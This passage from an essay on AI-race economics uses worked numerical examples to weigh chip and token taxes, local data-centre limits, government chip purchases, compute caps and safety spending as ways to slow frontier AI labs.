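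State governments have also subsidised these purchases. Ohio expected its sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment to cost $136 million in 2026, but it cost $1.6 billion, according to TechRadar's *‘They seem to have more money than God’*. Virginia and Georgia each lost almost $2 billion. The supply of chips to any one state is elastic, because a data centre planned for Texas can go to Ohio instead, but the states together can't attract chips that nobody has made. When supply is tight, chip makers capture much of the forgone tax, and repealing one state's exemption mostly moves data centres elsewhere.

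Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reports proposals to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Such a tax could speed up the race if labs pay it only on tokens they sell, because it would make serving customers less profitable, but not research. A lab with a fixed number of chips would then have reason to move some of them from customers to research. Also taxing the tokens that labs use internally would avoid this.

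Local limits on data centres most resemble the cap in the table. In the November 2026 elections, voters favoured restricting development in 52 of 53 local measures, according to Akin. Builders can avoid a local limit by going to the next county, just as they can avoid a single state's tax by going to another state. The limits would slow the race only if they covered so many places that chips sat idle for lack of buildings or power.

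A government can slow private AI labs without regulating them by buying chips they would otherwise use. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* sees merit in a government AI project that puts safety ahead of speed. Suppose such a project buys 200,000 chips. If supply is fixed at 2 million, private labs lose all 200,000, and the project costs $11 billion at the new price of $55,600. If the elasticity of supply is 3, factories make enough additional chips to cover most of the purchase, and private labs lose only about 48,000.

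Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that labs in democratic countries agree to limit their rate of progress, with an exemption from antitrust law. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that an outsider can't measure a rate of progress, since a data centre training a new model looks like one answering questions about recipes. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a study of races between countries, finds that fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, but that stopping attempts to get ahead requires detection. A cap on chips is easier to check than an agreement on speed, because inspectors can count chips, but it doesn't control how labs use them. Amodei concedes that limits on inputs may be "gameable".

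### Why scarcity may not hold for long

Computing power sold per quarter has been increasing about 2.5-fold a year. If a government cut it by 20 per cent once and then let it grow as before, sales would return to their old level in about three months. A cap slows the race for longer only if it also limits later growth.

The same is true of a lab that slows its own research. In Gan's scenario, cutting the research share from 50 to 25 per cent delays the end of the dangerous stretch by only about four months, from month 18 to month 22, because the slower lab has more compute by the time it reaches each stage.

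A chip tax that doesn't reduce supply this year may still reduce it in three years, because lower profits give companies less reason to build factories. Likewise, subsidies that only enrich chip makers today may pay for factories that speed up the race later. A government that wants revenue without slowing AI should therefore not assume that supply will stay fixed.

Better algorithms let labs make progress without more chips. Gan assumes that AI's help makes research ten times as productive over the 18 months, and that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute. Under those assumptions, a 20 per cent cut in compute slows research by only 11 per cent at any given level of capability. A government would have to cut research compute by 99 per cent to offset the tenfold gain entirely. Newer chips also weaken a cap that counts chips instead of computing power, since the B200 does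 about 2.5 times as much work as the H100.

### Safety teams as rival bidders

Safety researchers need many of the same chips and people as the labs' other teams, so a more intense race can price them out. An independent safety institute with $1 billion can buy 20,000 chips at $50,000 each. If the prize doubles, it can buy only 10,000 when supply is fixed, or 16,800 when the elasticity of supply is 3.

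Researchers are harder to afford. The researcher in the earlier example would have to give up $9.9 million a year to join an institute that paid only as much as a university or a bank. Some researchers accept less pay for work they prefer, but an institute that relies on them can't simply hire more people when it receives a larger grant.

A rising prize does less to reduce safety work inside a lab. Doubling the prize doubles what the lab gives up by using a chip for safety, but it also doubles what the lab would lose in a catastrophe. In the example where labs use up safety, the size of the prize doesn't affect how they divide their chips between speed and safety, but adding another lab does. This reasoning assumes that labs treat a catastrophe as the loss of the prize. A lab that ignored the danger would put every chip into speed.

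When inputs are scarce, spending on safety also slows the racing labs. If supply is fixed, every chip a safety institute buys is one that a racing lab can't have, and every researcher it hires away from model-building slows that work until the lab replaces her. In the two-lab example, buying 20,000 chips for $1 billion takes 1 per cent of the labs' supply. A lab benefits in the same way when it denies talent to a rival, but safety spending slows every racing lab. If supply is elastic, factories make more chips and most of the effect disappears.

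Giving labs money or chips for safety is less reliable. Jensen and colleagues point out that labs can use compute equally well for safety or performance, so a government that subsidises chips but can't observe how a lab uses them may speed up the race.

Requiring labs to devote a minimum share of compute to safety is more direct, but labs may take that compute from customers instead of from capability research. In Gan's model, when the safety share rises from 5 to 25 per cent, labs also raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent and leave nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75 to about 54 per cent. Real labs need revenue from customers, so they would probably have to take more of the safety compute from research than the labs in the model do.
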